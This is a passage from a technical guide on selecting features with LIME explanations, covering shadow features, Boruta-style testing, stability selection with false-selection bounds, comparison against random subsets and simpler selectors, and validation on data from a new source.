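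The grouping is too coarse if a classifier trained on one feature per group does noticeably worse on validation data from the training folds. The team should then raise the threshold or keep a second feature from the groups that matter, as with the two sensors whose average was more accurate than either reading alone.

### 3. Add shadow features and train the classifier

The team makes a shadow feature from each remaining feature by shuffling its values across rows. The shadow has the same values as the original but no real connection to the label, so any importance it gets must come from overfitting or from noise in LIME's estimates.

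The team has to add the shadows to the table before training the classifier. If it added them later, the classifier would not use them, and their LIME weights would reflect only sampling noise, not how much weight an overfitted classifier gives to useless features.

If the team has kept related features in groups, it should shuffle each group as a block, as *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) does. The values within a block then still come from the same row, which keeps the shadows realistic.

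Shadows double the number of columns, which can change the classifier, so the team should compare the classifier's validation accuracy with and without them. If adding the shadows lowers accuracy a lot, the weights may no longer describe the classifier the team wanted to explain. If accuracy is no better than guessing both with and without the shadows, ranking the features is pointless.

### 4. Explain a representative sample with several seeds

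The team randomly samples rows that are in the training folds but were not used to train the classifier. If some classes are rare, it samples each class separately. It then runs LIME on the sampled rows with several seeds, setting it to return weights for all columns.

Running LIME on 1,000 predictions with ten seeds each produces 10,000 explanations, which take 25 minutes at 0.15 seconds each. Liang and colleagues measured between about 0.10 and 0.55 seconds per explanation for random forests with 21 to 81 features, using 16 processor cores. At 0.55 seconds, the same job would take 92 minutes.

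How many predictions and seeds to use depends on the budget. To check whether the sample is large enough, the team can split the predictions into two random halves and rank the features in each. If the two top-ten lists differ by several features, the team needs more predictions or more seeds.

The team also measures each surrogate's fit on fresh perturbed samples. No single R-squared threshold works everywhere, so the team can flag the worst-fitting tenth of surrogates (an arbitrary share) and compute the feature ranking with and without them. Discarding them outright is risky because they may all explain examples of one kind, such as patients with a rare disease. If the two rankings select different features, a human should review the features that differ. If most of the fits are poor, the team should change LIME's settings before going further.

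### 5. Combine the weights by a rule fixed in advance

For tabular data, a reasonable rule is to average each feature's signed weights over the seeds for each prediction, take the absolute value, and then average over the predictions. For text, the average over appearances and the homogeneity-weighted score have done better in tests.

The team should write down its selection rule before seeing any accuracy scores. Six formulas and three kernel widths would give 18 rankings, and reporting only the best would exaggerate its accuracy, as probably happened when Phan and colleagues searched over set sizes. The team can still compare several rules on validation data from the training folds, as long as it chooses again in every fold.

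If another sensible rule gives a very different top ten, the selection depends heavily on the choice of rule, which the data did not determine. The team can compare both sets in step 8.

### 6. Keep features that beat the best shadow feature repeatedly

This step comes from Boruta, the selection method that Phan and colleagues used before LIME. *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) describes the procedure. In each round, Boruta reshuffles the shadow features, trains a random forest, and records a hit for every real feature that scores higher than the best shadow. It confirms features with significantly more hits than expected by chance and removes those with significantly fewer.

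Boruta normally uses permutation importance, but the team can use the combined LIME score instead. According to the current manual, the software accepts any function that returns one importance score per column (Kursa and Rudnicki (2026), in *Package {Boruta}*).

Suppose the team runs 20 rounds and keeps features that win at least 15. If each round were a fair coin toss, a feature would pass with probability 0.021, so about two of 100 such features would pass. Requiring 18 wins lowers the probability for each feature to 0.0002, or about 0.02 expected passes among 100. Boruta's default significance level is 0.01 divided by the number of features, which for 100 features would require 19 wins out of 20. These significance levels are conventions.

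However, the rounds are not independent, because they all use the same rows. A useless feature that happens to correlate with the label in those rows keeps that advantage in every round, while the shadows are reshuffled each time.

This matters a great deal for the luckiest feature. Suppose all 100 features are useless. On average, the luckiest of them is as lucky as the best of 100 shadows, so it wins half the rounds. But it wins nearly every round in some datasets and almost none in others. If the shadows' luck is independent from round to round, every number of wins from 0 to 20 is equally likely. The feature therefore wins at least 15 rounds in 6 of 21 datasets, or 29%, instead of 2.1%. It wins at least 19 in 2 of 21, or almost 10%. More rounds would not help, because they would use the same rows.

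Each round also needs its own random seed. *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features* (2026) notes that Boruta runs with the same seed share shuffled copies and other randomness, which makes their results agree more than they should.

If hardly any features beat the best shadow, then the classifier, LIME or both are too noisy to support a selection. Boruta labels features "tentative" when it can neither confirm nor reject them. The team can run more rounds for these or leave them out.

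A feature can pass this test and still not belong in a small set. Boruta looks for every relevant feature, and Kursa and Rudnicki warn that its results can include redundant ones. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, it confirmed 20. The data contained five informative features and 15 combinations of them, so most of the 20 relevant features were redundant.

### 7. Repeat on resampled data and keep features selected often

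Stability selection tests whether the choice of a feature depends on a few particular rows. The team repeatedly draws a random half of the training rows, runs the selection procedure on them, and counts how often each feature is selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, consider 100 half-samples sufficient in practice. For each half-sample, the team could select the top ten features, leaving out any that don't rank above the best shadow feature.

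They also derived a limit on the expected number of false selections, $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p},$$

where $p$ is the number of candidate features, $q$ is the average number selected per run, and $\pi$ is the share of runs in which a feature must appear to be kept. With 10 of 100 features per run and a threshold of 90%, the limit is $\frac{1}{0.8}\times\frac{100}{100}=1.25$. At most 11 features can reach that threshold, because the selection frequencies of all the features add up to no more than ten.

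The table gives the limit for other choices with 100 candidates.

| Features selected per run | Threshold 60% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 5 |

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that thresholds between 60% and 90% usually give similar results, so the choice within that range is a convention. However, with ten features per run, the guaranteed limit is four times as high at 60% as at 90%. The limit also rises when there are fewer candidates. If grouping leaves 60 features, selecting ten per run gives a limit of 2.1 at the 90% threshold.

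The formula assumes that the selection treats all useless features alike and does no worse than random guessing. Correlations among the useless features or differences in LIME's noise can violate the first assumption. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider the second harmless, but it may fail for LIME. In Liang and colleagues' simulation with strongly correlated features, LIME ranked independent noise above the real signal.

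*Variable selection with error control* (2011) offers a version that uses both halves of every split. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), its limits don't require either assumption. But they apply to the number of kept features that the underlying selector would rarely choose, not the number that are truly useless, so they don't protect against a useless feature that LIME selects often.

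An example from Meinshausen and Bühlmann shows how stability selection can help. They took measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and shuffled the measurements for all but six genes. The Lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all unshuffled.

If few features appear in even 60% of the runs, the selection depends too much on which rows are in the sample, unless near-copies are replacing one another across runs. If two near-copies each appear in half of the runs, but never together, neither reaches 60% even though one of them is always present. Before concluding that the selection is unstable, the team should count how often at least one feature from each group of near-copies appears.

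#### Keeping the running time down

Steps 4, 6 and 7 involve one main set of explanations, 20 shadow rounds and 100 half-samples. If each took 25 minutes, the total would be about 50 hours. Repeating everything in five folds and once more on all the data would take almost 13 days, not counting training the classifiers.

The repeated runs can use smaller samples, though this makes weak features harder to detect. Explaining 200 predictions with two seeds takes one minute at 0.15 seconds per explanation, which brings the total to 145 minutes per fold, or 14.5 hours for all six runs. The comparison with the shadow features remains fair because they have the same number of predictions and seeds as the real features.

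A team can save more time by skipping the 20 separate shadow rounds, since every half-sample already has newly shuffled shadows. It can also stop early if the features from one fold do no better than random ones in step 8, because a full run is then unlikely to be worthwhile.

### 8. Retrain and compare at the same size

The team trains new classifiers on LIME's ten features and on ten features from each simpler method, using the same folds and tuning for all of them. It also trains one on all the features to see how much accuracy the smaller sets lose.

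| Method | How it chooses ten features | Main weakness | Cost with 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | Draws ten at random, many times, and averages the scores | Uses no information about the features | 100 trainings for 100 draws |
| Permutation importance | Keeps the ten whose shuffling lowers held-out accuracy most | Correlated features can hide each other's importance | 500,000 classifier outputs for 1,000 rows and five shuffles |
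| L1-penalized logistic regression | Raises a penalty on the size of the coefficients until ten are not zero | Misses interactions, and chooses among correlated features somewhat arbitrarily | Usually seconds |
| Recursive elimination | Trains a classifier, drops the weakest feature, and repeats until ten remain | Never reconsiders a feature it has dropped | 90 trainings |

Random subsets are the most important comparison because they can do as well as the full feature set. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on 200 random features from a gene dataset, about 0.4% of the total, did about as well as classifiers trained on all the features, even when the test data came from a different dataset. When the training and test samples came from the same dataset, 20 random features were enough. If a LIME selection matched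 the full set on such data, that would show only that the features were highly redundant.

*Worse than Random* (2026) averages the scores of 100 random selections, which is a reasonable convention. It notes that a selector should clearly beat random choice when only a few features carry the relevant information. If only five of the 100 features are useful, a random set of ten contains 0.5 useful features on average.

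Permutation importance is probably the strongest low-compute alternative for a nonlinear classifier, because it uses the true labels and works with any model. It needs 500,000 classifier outputs in this example, while 10,000 LIME explanations need 50 million. Like the deletion check, it can miss features that carry overlapping information, and it creates unrealistic rows. Goldwasser and Hooker describe a conditional version that replaces values with ones consistent with the other features, but it requires a model of how the features are related.

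L1-penalized regression is the classification counterpart of the Lasso. The team should put all features on the same scale first, because the penalty otherwise depends on their units. Recursive elimination needs a classifier that gives its own importance scores, or another way to rank features after each round of training. In Ambroise and McLachlan's experiments, recursive elimination cut thousands of genes to about 64 with little change in the corrected error, but the error rose sharply when fewer genes were kept. The method hardly improved accuracy, but a team that wants fewer features would still count this result as a success.

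A simple ranking can also match a more careful method. Kursa and Rudnicki split the Madelon data into training and test sets ten times and repeated the selection on each training set. A random forest with all 500 features had an average test error of 29%. The average fell to 10.4% with the features that Boruta confirmed, and to 10.6% with the same number of features from the top of a single forest's ranking. Boruta's repeated rounds were useful for deciding how many features to keep, but hardly improved the choice of features.

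Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Suppose the test folds contain 1,000 rows in total. The classifiers trained on LIME's set are right and those trained on the other set wrong on 35 rows, and the reverse is true on 25. LIME's set then gives an accuracy one percentage point higher, but the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{35+25}/1000$, or 0.8 points. Researchers usually look for a difference of at least two standard errors, which is somewhat lenient here because the classifiers from different folds share much of their training data.

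The selection has failed if LIME's set scores no better than a typical random subset. If it beats random subsets but not the sets chosen by permutation importance or L1-penalized regression, LIME's ranking contains useful information, but the team could have obtained it with much less computation. Testing more than one type of classifier is also worthwhile because LIME's features in the depression study helped a neural network but not a random forest.

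### 9. Test on data from another source

Cross-validation can't detect a spurious feature that works equally well in every fold. If the team suspects such features, it needs labeled data from another hospital, company or time period. When the existing data come from several sources, the team can leave out one source at a time and run the whole selection procedure on the others.

Lee and Miyamoto ran a test of this kind. After removing redundant features, they ranked the remaining 11 by the average of permutation importance and SHAP, and retrained the model on the top five. They compared the retrained model with the original on 40 new materials, which contained transition metals or had more elements than the compounds in the original data. The table gives the typical error in electron volts.

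| Test data | All 18 features | Top five features |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds like those in training | 0.247 | 0.254 |
| New kinds of material | 0.460 | 0.348 |

The smaller model was slightly worse on familiar compounds, but its error was 24% lower on new ones. This suggests that a smaller feature set can work better on unfamiliar data, although the researchers did not use LIME. One feature, a calculation of the same band gap that takes less computing power, was by far the most important, so many five-feature sets that included it might have done well.

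The team should test classifiers trained on LIME's feature set, the simpler methods' sets and the full set on data from the new source. If accuracy drops much more with LIME's set than with the others, LIME's set probably contains spurious features. A similar drop with every set may only mean that the new data are harder to predict. Once the team has used the new source to choose between sets, it is no longer an independent test, so a final accuracy estimate would require more data.

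### Deciding how to use LIME

When several rows apply, a failed check takes priority over good accuracy.

| What the team finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| LIME's set beats random subsets and the simpler methods by at least two standard errors, and most of its features recur across half-samples | Use LIME to select features |
| LIME's set beats random subsets but does no better than a simpler method | Use the simpler method |
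| No method beats random subsets | Choose the features that are cheapest to collect, and check the accuracy of that set |
| The weights pass the faithfulness checks, but some top features look leaked or spurious | Use LIME only to flag features for human review, then retrain without the bad ones and start again |
| LIME's set does well on the original source but much worse than the others on a new one | Use LIME only to flag features for human review |
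| The weights fail the faithfulness checks, or few features beat the best shadow | Use another selector |
| The table has thousands of features | Use another selector, at least for the first cut |
| The team can't afford repeated LIME runs | Use another selector, and explain a few dozen predictions for human review |
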